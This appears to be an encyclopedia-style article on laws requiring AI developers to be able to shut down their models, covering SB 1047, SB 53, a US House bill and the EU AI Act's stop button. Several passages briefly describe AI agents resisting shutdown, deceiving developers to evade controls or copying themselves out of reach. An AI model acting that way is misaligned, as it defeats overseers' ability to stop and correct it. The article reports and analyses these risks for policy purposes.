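# Laws requiring AI developers to be able to shut their models down

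## What it means to require a shutdown capability

A shutdown law requires a company that builds an AI model to have a way of halting it quickly in place before anything goes wrong. The best-known attempt is California's SB 1047, which the state's legislature passed in 2024 and its governor vetoed. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain proposed several more in 2026, some of which would also let an official order the shutdown. Supporters and opponents usually call the required capability a "kill switch". The law professor Oren Perez, whose study *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares AI with escalators, chemical plants and railways, considers the phrase misleading because stopping something well requires more than a device. It also requires a person with the authority to act, evidence good enough to act on, and a rule about what happens afterwards.

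The dispute over these laws is largely about how preparing for a shutdown in advance changes what happens in an emergency. A company with fine-grained controls may be able to switch off one dangerous function for a day and leave everything else running. The same controls may also make it easy for officials to switch off much more, for reasons nobody had in mind when the law passed. The answer depends partly on the engineering, so this section starts with what a shutdown would have to stop.

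### Models, weights and hosted services

The developer is the company that creates the model; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the largest. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that determine what output it produces from a given input. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and other data, often for weeks or months, and adjust these numbers a little at a time. The result is, in effect, a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks is called inference.

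Most customers of the large developers never have a copy of that file. They use a hosted service, in which a machine in a data centre runs the model and sends them the results. They either type into a website or have their own software send requests over the internet, each with an access key that identifies the account to bill. A customer can also set the model to work as an agent, which pursues a task through many steps, perhaps for hours, using tools such as a web browser or another company's software.

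A developer can shut down a model it hosts by refusing all requests to it, because every request passes through the developer's own systems. But a popular model runs as many copies on many machines, often in several data centres, so there is no single off switch, as Axios noted in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Cloud companies also sell access to some models from their own machines, and the developer may need their help to shut those copies down.

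### Three different legal instruments

A legislature can enact three kinds of provision that public debate tends to confuse. A *capability duty* requires the company to be able to stop its model, whether or not anyone ever tells it to. An *order power* lets an official order a model, a service or a data centre to be shut down. A *disclosure duty* is much weaker than either, because it only requires the company to tell the public whether it has the capability, and a company that doesn't can comply by saying so.

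The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, has one subsection requiring a shutdown capability and a neighbouring one allowing the government to order a shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, presents these as separate provisions. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown.

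In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out amendments to SB 53, the narrower successor to SB 1047, that would have required large developers to publish whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident. The committee stressed that the bill did not require developers to have that ability. The committee's September analysis no longer listed the shutdown disclosure among the ten subjects that a developer's published safety framework must cover. The law firm ZwillGen points out that SB 53 as enacted also lacks SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement.

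A capability duty and an order power can each exist without the other. A company might have excellent shutdown controls that no official may order it to use. Perez lists a duty to shut a model down when some event occurs as a further category. A capability duty does not include this, so a developer could maintain its controls perfectly, never use them and still comply. Conversely, an official may have the power to give an order that the company lacks the means to obey precisely. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so the result was in practice a worldwide shutdown, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

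Perez has some evidence on whether the means or the authority to stop a system is more often missing. He had two language models from rival companies independently code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of harm involving AI, and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In 972, nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those, he judged a stop possible but absent. In 506 of the 632, the gap was legal, meaning the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to compel their use. This seems to favour powers to order a shutdown over duties to maintain the capability for one. For highly autonomous systems, however, technical gaps outnumbered legal ones by 30 to 5.

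The reversal is suggestive at best. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots, so only a handful involved the kind of software agents that shutdown bills mainly cover. Perez also warns that the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the exercise. He classed deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal total.

### Stopping a hosted model

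A developer takes a hosted model out of service in five steps, whether by choice or under an order.

1. The developer refuses new requests. Software at the entrance to the service, which already checks keys and counts usage, starts to return an error. The refusal can cover everybody, or one account, or one kind of request if the developer has a filter able to recognise it. A milder variant slows the service down and leaves it open.

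2. It ends the sessions and agents already running. A chat reply usually finishes by itself before long, but an agent may carry on for hours, and programs that it has started on other machines may keep going after the model itself has fallen silent. Somebody has to cancel those too, which is only possible with a record of what each agent started.

3. It revokes access keys. Customers' keys open the model. An agent may also hold keys of its own to mailboxes, code stores or cloud accounts, and for as long as those remain valid, whatever it left running can still use them. Axios describes a commercial product built around this problem, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

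4. It switches customers to an older model. Hospitals, banks and software firms may have built the newer one into their daily work, and an earlier version that does the job less well is often better than an error message. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety policy in which a return to a previous version is a response to misuse, alongside withdrawal of the model altogether.

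5. It keeps the weights and the logs. Investigators need the records of what the model did, and without the weights nobody can restart it. A company under an order would have to preserve both under the House bill.

Most of these steps can be broad or narrow, but the developer's choices long before an emergency determine which options will be available. To cut off one user, the developer must be able to tell that user from the others. To disable one function, such as help with finding security holes in software, it needs a filter that blocks those requests but allows ordinary programming questions. Such filters miss some requests they should block and block some they should allow. The House bill would require the ability to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. It would also direct the Secretary to consider a graduated response, with measures ranging from slowing a model to shutting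 it down fully, depending on the danger.

How quickly a developer stops a model depends on its default response to an alarm as well as on its tools. Axios reports that OpenAI responders who are alerted to an agent that appears to be doing something dangerous must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under the opposite default, the agent would keep running if responders were unsure.

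Unlike a train, a sufficiently capable agent may work out how its operators intend to stop it and act to prevent them. Perez treats this as the feature that sets AI apart from older machinery, though he found only two cases of it among his 1,213 incidents, one of them a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Half of his incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before agents were in wide use, so the low count is weak evidence that the risk is small. The sensible precaution is to put the controls where the agent cannot reach them: at the point where requests enter the service, in the systems that issue keys, and in the data centre.

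### Stopping a training run

Shutting down a model during training means stopping an expensive computation spread across thousands of chips that must stay in step, with no customers to warn or sessions to close. Chips fail regularly in a run of that size, so developers already save checkpoints. A checkpoint is a copy of the current weights and the other information the training software needs to resume from the same point.

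An orderly stop uses the same routine. The developer lets the current step finish, saves a checkpoint and confirms that the copy is sound. It then releases the machines to its other projects or back to the cloud company that rents them out. To resume, it gathers enough machines and loads the checkpoint. A sudden stop, such as one caused by a power cut, skips the final save and loses the work done since the previous checkpoint.

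An illustrative calculation, with round numbers that do not come from any company's accounts, gives a sense of proportion. Let a developer train on 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, and let it save a checkpoint every 30 minutes. The run then costs

50,000 × $2 = $100,000 an hour.

The worst moment for a sudden stop is just before a save is due, when half an hour of work disappears. That is $50,000 of computing. A stop at a random moment would lose about half as much on average. Now let the halt last two weeks while the developer goes on paying for the idle chips:

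14 days × 24 hours × $100,000 = $33.6 million.

The idle time costs 672 times as much as the lost work. In both cases, the partly trained model survives.

The calculation leaves out the hours it takes to reload and test the run, and the advantage that competitors gain in the meantime, which a developer might care about more than the rent. It also assumes that the chips sit idle. A developer that must pause only one run can save most of the $33.6 million by giving the machines to another project, but it can't do this if it must pause all its training. The cost therefore depends heavily on how long the halt lasts and how much it covers, and hardly at all on how abruptly it begins. For training at least, a duty to have the capability looks cheap, since it requires little beyond what developers already do, but using the capability is expensive.

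### Copies that the developer cannot reach

The discussion so far assumes that the developer runs the model on machines it controls or rents, but three kinds of copies can run elsewhere. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download and run without asking. Thieves may steal weights that a developer meant to keep private. And some business customers run licensed copies on their own premises, often to keep their data on site.

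The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted in July 2025 that developers cannot fully shut down open-weight models under any circumstance, and it limited its proposed disclosure duty to developers that retain control. Shutting down copies on customers' premises may be possible. NEPIC, a British process-industry association, explains in *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* that the simplest switch disconnects a user from a data centre, and that shutting down a local copy is harder. Someone must be able to access the device remotely to send the command, and the owner must not have tampered with the device to block it.

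Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) wrote *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* for governments that might one day want to halt dangerous AI work altogether. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They separate three capacities that authorities could need: to restrict training, to restrict inference, and to restrict post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training come too late to contain it, so authorities must act on inference.

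On their account, the difficulty of an emergency shutdown depends on where the copies are. If a system remains inside data centres, shutting it down is relatively straightforward. If it has spread to large numbers of personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down at all. The options they list for further research in that case are switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics across a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and pervasive cyberweapons. An official who used any of these would have no more targeted option left, and would do great harm to people with no connection to the model.

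Barnett and colleagues also grade the technical readiness of the measures they survey. Data-centre controls, such as switches that disable the chips, get the top grade, meaning that the researchers see no technological hurdle. Securing weights against theft gets the middle grade. The lowest grade goes to controls built into the chips themselves and to models that run only on particular hardware, which would make them of little use to a thief. The grades, which the researchers call preliminary, are the judgement of three people. The ordering matters for the law because a duty on developers to maintain a shutdown capability works only while the weights remain under their control, and so depends on security measures that a shutdown clause does not itself provide.

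### Whether a stop can be undone

A stop is technically reversible if the developer can restart what it stopped and return it to its former state. It is legally reversible if the order behind it expires, or if someone can lift or overturn the order soon enough for a restart to be useful.

A hosted model with its weights intact might be back online within hours of a decision to restore it, but it could stay offline for months because nobody has a duty to make that decision. In the illustrative training run, every extra day that an official takes to lift the order costs $2.4 million, however good the checkpoint. A shutdown can also be impossible to undo even after the order is lifted. The company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* allows deletion of the model and its components as a last resort. If a company deleted every copy, a court that overturned the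 order a week later could not restore the model.

Existing rules deal poorly with both preservation and resumption. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found that none fully specifies what a company must preserve or when it may resume operation. The House bill covers the preservation of weights but sets no date on which an order lapses, and the order would stay in force while a company's petition for reconsideration was pending. Some losses cannot be reversed, whatever the rules require. An agent stopped midway through moving a company's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started, and customers who have switched to a competitor may not return.

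### Two rival expectations, and four questions

Barnett and colleagues end their paper with a short statement of both expectations that divide people over shutdown laws. They concede that their measures would greatly expand governmental authority over AI development. They also argue that targeted oversight now could avoid heavier intrusion later, because regulating dangerous AI after its release would need to be far more invasive, if it were possible at all.

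The hope is that preparation will give officials options short of shutting down the whole service, and make a quick and safe restart more likely. On this view, officials who face a danger will do something. They can settle for shutting off the dangerous function or user if the company can isolate it, but otherwise they have to choose between shutting down the whole service and doing nothing.

Critics can accept all of this about a single emergency and still expect better shutdown tools to weaken restraint over time. An official needs a very good reason to demand a shutdown that takes days of improvised engineering and visibly harms thousands of businesses, but a weaker reason may be enough when it takes a single message to a company that has rehearsed the procedure. A mechanism that Congress or Parliament approved for runaway agents will also work equally well against a model whose answers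 embarrass a minister. A government with better tools might therefore act more narrowly each time but much more often. Better tools will weaken restraint if the trouble and expense of acting are mainly what hold officials back today, but they need not if the main restraint is legal.

Argument alone cannot settle that, and much of the answer depends on the details of particular laws and episodes. Four questions show how these differ.

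The power to shut a model down may lie with the developer's own engineers, a minister, a judge or the operator of a data centre, and the person who decides need not be the one who carries the decision out. When a company has to carry out a shutdown order, people there can object to it, or at least record what it covered. An official who can shut the model down directly does not have to go through those people.

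The trigger for a shutdown can range from a defined event, such as a number of deaths or an attempt by the model to evade its controls, to an official's opinion that a risk exists. Perez adds that it also matters whose knowledge counts. The developer usually understands the model best but also has the most to lose from a stop, so a law has an obvious weakness if it either relies on the developer's judgement alone or ignores it.

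A shutdown may stop one account, one function, one model, everything the company offers, or a data center that also serves unrelated customers. How much stops depends on both what the law permits and what the company has built, because a narrow order can still take down the whole service if nobody can carry it out as written.

A shutdown order may lapse after a fixed number of days unless the official renews it and gives reasons, or it may run until the official lifts it. An open-ended order shifts the burden of justification from the official to the company, which has to argue for restarting while its service is down and its customers are looking for alternatives.

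## California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have left almost every decision about a shutdown to the developer. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the means to shut it down. It would also have had to state in writing when it would use them, but the bill gave no official the power to order a shutdown. Much of the public argument in 2024 was about a stronger duty than this, which the early drafts partly explain.

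State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. He wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Besides being able to shut their models down, developers would have had to protect them from theft, test them for dangerous abilities, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

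### Which developers had the duty

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that both houses passed covered a new model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training started. The developer estimated this cost itself, and the estimate had to be reasonable. A company that fine-tuned an existing covered model (trained it further) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

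The shutdown duty probably applied to no model that existed at the time. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) put the most advanced models of June 2024 at roughly a tenth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A state agency could have changed the operation counts from 2027, but the dollar figures could change only with inflation or through new legislation. This would have kept small companies out of the law's scope even as computing became cheaper. Committee staff acknowledged that the legislature might therefore have to act again if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million to train.

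### What the developer had to be able to stop

Section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model the developer controlled, and all derivatives the developer controlled. A derivative was, roughly, a copy, whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software. Section 22603(a)(2) required that, before beginning the initial training, the developer be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", a term the bill did not define. Developers could choose their own method, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the August text from the bill's supporters.

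SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to take everything offline at once. It left narrower controls, such as blocking a single user or disabling a single function, to each company, and those controls alone would not have satisfied the law. The term "cessation of operation" allowed a developer to keep the model's weights, but no clause required it to keep them, and none set terms for a restart.

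One provision required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to "take into account, as appropriate" the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. The provision mentioned the shutdown of "particular covered model derivatives", so the developer could apparently treat some copies differently from others. For example, if an electricity company had built a copy into the software that balances supply and demand, the developer could have warned the company first or shut that copy down last.

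I would not put much weight on this provision, though, and an electricity company could not have relied on it. The developer alone judged what was appropriate. It had no duty to find out beforehand which customers ran critical infrastructure, and it would have struggled to find out during an emergency. Legislators added the provision late, as it was not in the committee text of June 2024.

The August text also contained what appears to be a drafting error. In June, a lightly fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative regardless of what the fine-tuning cost. In August, it counted only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the August text excluded a version that the developer had cheaply adapted for, say, medical questions. A court would probably have held that this version was still a covered model, since more than 10^26 operations had gone into training it, but a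 developer unwilling to comply could have argued otherwise.

### Who decided when to stop

The bill required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, which had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown (section 22603(a)(3)(H)). The bill itself listed no event that obliged a developer to do so. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety, and the Attorney General could read the full version on request.

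The developer chose the conditions for a shutdown, but it had to set them in writing in advance and then follow them. A neighbouring provision required it to implement the protocol as written and to make senior staff responsible for compliance. If a company had promised a full shutdown whenever its model copied itself to an outside server, and then failed to carry one out when that happened, it would have broken the law.

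This gave developers a reason to promise little. The bill did require protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to check compliance. But a developer could still have set a very demanding condition for shutdown, or amended the protocol before that condition arose, as long as it published any material change within 30 days. The Attorney General could have argued that a weak protocol breached the developer's duty to take reasonable care, but that dispute would have been slow and of little use in an emergency.

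Section 22603(c) came closer to requiring a shutdown. It prohibited a developer from using a covered model or making it available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. A developer that discovered such a risk after release would presumably have had to fix the model or withdraw it. The prohibition did not apply to use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation, so it would not have stopped a training run. None of these duties applied where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a contract between the developer and a federal government body.

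### The second switch, at the computing cluster

SB 1047 also placed a shutdown duty on companies that rent out very large groups of machines. A computing cluster, in the bill's terms, had fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold for a covered model. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum and would take longer.

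When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records. Section 22604(a)(6) also required the operator to be able to promptly shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

The operator's shutdown capability was less selective than the developer's because it covered all of the customer's models on the cluster, including any too small to count as covered models. The operator did not have to state in writing when it would use the capability, and only developers were instructed to consider critical infrastructure. The bill did not specify who could ask an operator to shut models down. It gave officials no power over data centres like the one that British lawmakers proposed in 2026, so the contract between operator and customer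 would presumably have determined who could ask. An operator might still have shut down a developer's models after the developer had decided against it.

Earlier drafts were narrower in one respect. The 20 March version required cluster operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). The June committee amendments replaced those words with a description of the machines.

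### How the clause changed

The developer's duty changed more. The main question was how far it extended to copies on other people's machines.

| Version | Copies that a full shutdown had to stop | Models that needed the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2024 | All copies and derivatives on machines in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Covered models without a safety exemption |
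| 5 June 2024 | Copies held by the original developer or by a cluster operator, except under certain standard licences | Covered models without a safety exemption |
| Committee amendments, 18 June 2024 | "A covered model", and the derivatives that the developer controls | All covered models |
| Final text, August 2024 | The covered models and derivatives that the developer controls | All covered models |

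The shutdown clause in the 16 April print of *Senate Bill No. 1047* referred to "a person", which the bill defined as almost any individual or private organisation. Read literally, the clause required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, which no developer can do once it has published the weights. The clause would thus have ruled out open-weight release for any covered model that did not qualify for an exemption. A more lenient reading takes "a person" to mean whoever is carrying out the shutdown, normally the developer. But the text did not say so, and a company about to spend $100 million on training would want clearer wording.

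The 5 June version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. This was still a problem because many people run open-weight models on rented machines in large clusters, so the drafters added an exception for models that users had obtained under a licence that was neither discretionary nor separately negotiated. Such a licence has standard terms that anyone can accept, like those attached to a downloadable model. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, complained that the exception was too hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

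The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the definition needed revision. Its amendments of 18 June limited the shutdown duty for derivative models to those that the developer controlled. Committee staff explained that developers could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, without changing the model itself. They wrote that people who downloaded models could "rest easy" that the files would not contain a kill switch that nobody could remove.

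The amended definition still had two ambiguities. It required the cessation of "any of" the three listed items, so a developer might have claimed to comply if it could stop training and nothing else. The second item was "a covered model", with no mention of control. The duty did not cover derivatives outside the developer's control, such as an unmodified copy on a stranger's computer, but that copy was arguably also a covered model and therefore subject to the duty. The final text changed "any" to "all" and added "controlled by a developer" to the second item.

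The duty came to cover more models, even as it was narrowed to fewer copies. Until June, a developer could avoid it by showing in advance that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. The April version required the developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of such capabilities, and the version of 5 June required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have them. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, since a developer would have to test a model before being allowed to train it. The committee removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model needed a shutdown capability, even if it expected the model to be harmless.

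### What the Attorney General or a court could have ordered

Under each of these versions of the bill, the Attorney General would have had to sue to shut down a model, and a judge would have decided. The versions differed in how much guidance they gave the judge about shutdowns.

The 5 June version of the bill let a court order the full shutdown of a covered model or the deletion of the model and its weights. Deletion required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The condition for a shutdown was less clear. Committee staff described harm or imminent threat as a requirement for both remedies, but the text applied it only to the paragraph that covered deletion. A separate clause barred courts from ordering a shutdown for violations before 2026 if the model posed no imminent threat. This clause would have been unnecessary if the general rule already prevented such orders.

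The same version would have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to describe which AI incidents would likely amount to a state of emergency and what the Governor could order after proclaiming one. An advisory committee would have advised him on when to do so. The final text omitted both the division and its emergency role. It left the Governor's general emergency powers unchanged, with no guidance on how they might apply to a model.

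The final text also no longer mentioned court-ordered shutdown or deletion. Section 22606 let the Attorney General seek an injunction, damages and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which probably still allowed a judge to order a shutdown. An injunction enforcing section 22603(c) would have had much the same effect, because it would have required the developer to stop offering a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, gives a milder example in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). A court might require a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before continuing to distribute its model commercially.

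Civil penalties against developers were harder to obtain. They generally required a violation that caused death, injury or damage to property, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Consider a developer that spent $100 million on computing and never built a shutdown capability. If the Attorney General found out before anything went wrong, he could ask a court to order the developer to build one, but the developer would pay no penalty. If people then died because nobody could stop the model, the maximum for a first violation would be

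10% × $100 million = $10 million,

and for a later violation $30 million, with damages on top. Cluster operators faced much smaller penalties, starting at $50,000, but they could incur them without any harm.

*Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, says Anthropic had asked for the limits on enforcement before harm occurs. The bill's harm requirement applied to civil penalties but not to injunctions, and the Future of Life Institute reads it the same way. Brookings therefore overstates the limits when it says the Attorney General could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

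### The objections and the replies

Open-source developers objected to the shutdown clause mainly because they could not control every copy of their models. The Chamber of Commerce raised this objection with the legislature on their behalf, arguing that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for harmful uses they could neither foresee nor block. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, objected to the bill more generally. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" on which startups and small businesses rely.

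The bill's defenders answered the shutdown complaint by changing the text, and their answer was sound under the final wording. A company that published its model's weights and also ran a hosted service would have needed to be able to shut down only the service.

After the August amendments, open-weight developers no longer had reason to worry about SB 1047's shutdown clause, but they still had reason to worry about liability, which had never depended on that clause. A developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives of its model did not cause critical harm, including derivatives outside its control. Brookings notes that determined users could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore have found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. Brookings adds that existing negligence law may already impose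 a similar standard.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the bill's most prominent academic critic, argued that the kill-switch provision would destroy open-source AI because developers cannot control a model once they have released it. Some defenders called this a misrepresentation, because the June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty for derivatives to copies that the developer controlled. Brookings is more cautious and accepts that the unqualified phrase "a covered model" could have caused confusion.

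I think Li had the stronger argument, at least until August. The bill's text when she wrote supported her reading about as well as her opponents'. Brookings also claims that earlier versions had unambiguously required the developer to control the model, but the April definition refers to "a person", which does not support that claim. The legislature later added the words her objection called for.

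Investors mostly attacked the bill's penalties and reach, which affected the shutdown duty indirectly. Y Combinator, which funds startups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. At the time, the bill required developers to certify under penalty of perjury that they met its requirements, including the shutdown requirement. A founder might have feared prosecution if the shutdown switch failed after he certified that it worked. Wiener replied that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury", and Brookings points out that a perjury conviction in California requires a person to state as true something they know to be false. The legislature removed the perjury provision anyway.

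Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, claimed that the bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned a model, whatever the cost. If so, a small startup adapting a large model would have needed its own shutdown capability. Brookings replied that the firm had misread the definition of a developer. The final text clearly supports Brookings. A company spending less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a developer, and it had duties under the bill only if it also operated a large cluster.

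Wiener's general defence was that the bill required little of developers. Two days before the Assembly vote, he called it a "reasonable, light-touch bill" (Fortune, 2024), and he maintained that it would not impede innovation. This was a fair description of the shutdown clause, since a developer that hosts its own model can refuse all requests to it and already saves checkpoints of its training runs.

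### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, before it drew most of its national attention. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

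The Assembly privacy committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reproduces at length Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and none of them refers to the shutdown clause. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or worse. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing.

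Newsom's reasons for the veto have some bearing on a shutdown duty. SB 1047 based the duty on the size of the training run, so it would have required a switch for a large model that only drafted advertisements but not for a small one that controlled a chemical plant. But this is an objection to which models the bill covered. Newsom agreed in his veto message that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that it needed "proactive guardrails". The veto is therefore weak evidence that he thought a shutdown capability too costly or too dangerous to require.

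### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to propose a different approach. Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their June 2025 report focused on transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on its recommendations.

California nearly revived the shutdown requirement in a weaker form in July 2025, when the committee proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. The law that Newsom signed in September requires neither the disclosure nor the capability.

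The remaining requirement is more general. The developer must explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. In the July text, these included a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and a loss of control over a model that led to injury or damage. A developer could hardly write a convincing plan for either without mentioning how it would stop the model. But it may choose what to promise, and if the plan doesn't mention shutdown, a reader cannot tell whether the developer lacks the capability.

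New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not require developers to be able to shut their models down either. Like SB 53, it relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. In California, a developer must follow the framework it publishes, so it has a duty to maintain a shutdown capability only if it commits to one there.

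## Stop functions in the EU AI Act and other laws in force

The European Union has enacted a duty to build a stop function, but it applies to particular uses of AI, not to models as such. The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, forms part of a medical device or helps run a water supply. The European duty is meant to let someone like a waterworks employee halt one program, whereas California's broader SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to halt an entire model.

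### The stop button in Article 14

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override its output, among other things. Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must also be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

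Article 14 does not define a safe state, which can be quite different from simply switching the software off. Suppose that a town's AI software decides how fast the pumps fill a storage tank. In this invented example, the tank has room for 2,000 cubic metres of water and contains 1,600. The pumps deliver 500 cubic metres an hour, and the town uses 300. An operator notices the software behaving oddly and cuts its power. What happens next depends on how the engineers connected the pumps. If the pumps carry on at the last speed the software set, the tank gains 200 cubic metres an hour and overflows after

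400 ÷ 200 = 2 hours.

If the pumps stop along with the software, the tank runs dry after

1,600 ÷ 300 = about 5.3 hours.

Pressure in the pipes would fall before then, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater in through leaks. At night, when the town uses only 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank would overflow after one hour with the pumps on or run dry after sixteen with them off, so neither state is safe for long.

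A safe halt would switch the pumps to a simpler control system. For instance, a float switch could start them when the water falls below one level and stop them when it rises above another, while an alarm calls an operator. Someone has to install and test this fallback beforehand. The compliance guide *EU AI Act human oversight* therefore treats halting in a safe state as a different engineering problem from stopping execution.

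The pumps also need this fallback if the software relies on a model that another company hosts, because the model's developer could withdraw it or an official could order a shutdown. A broad shutdown does less damage when customers have prepared for one, so a duty like Article 14(4)(e) could also make it safer for developers or officials to shut a model down in an emergency.

Article 14 requires the overseer to have the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider of recruitment software might argue that a recruiter who can ignore a ranking has little need for a stop button. The provider must build oversight measures into the system when technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. A software company could therefore leave the waterworks to install the float switch, provided the company had identified the need for one. Article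 14 doesn't specify when the overseer must stop the system or what has to happen before a restart.

### Which systems need one, and when

No high-risk system has to meet Article 14 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, started on schedule.

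| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as water supply and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 |

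A high-risk system lawfully on the market before the duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. Having one unit on the market by then is enough, so a company that sells a single copy of its water software in November 2027 could keep selling the identical product for years without a stop function. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, so a municipal waterworks may get a stop function before a private water company does.

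Providers may also dispute whether their software is high-risk. Software in a water supply counts only if it is a safety component. Under the Omnibus's new definition, this means that the software is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or that its failure would endanger people or property. According to the preamble, software intended solely for purposes such as efficiency has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A company might therefore describe its pump software as a way to save electricity. The software should still count as high-risk if its failure could leave a town without water, but the waterworks would have to wait for a regulator or a court to decide.

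For some products, the stop requirement may move to other laws. The Omnibus took industrial machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must add requirements to the EU's machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Article 14. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 14 and 20 where existing product law already protects people at least as well.

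### The duty to correct, disable or withdraw a system

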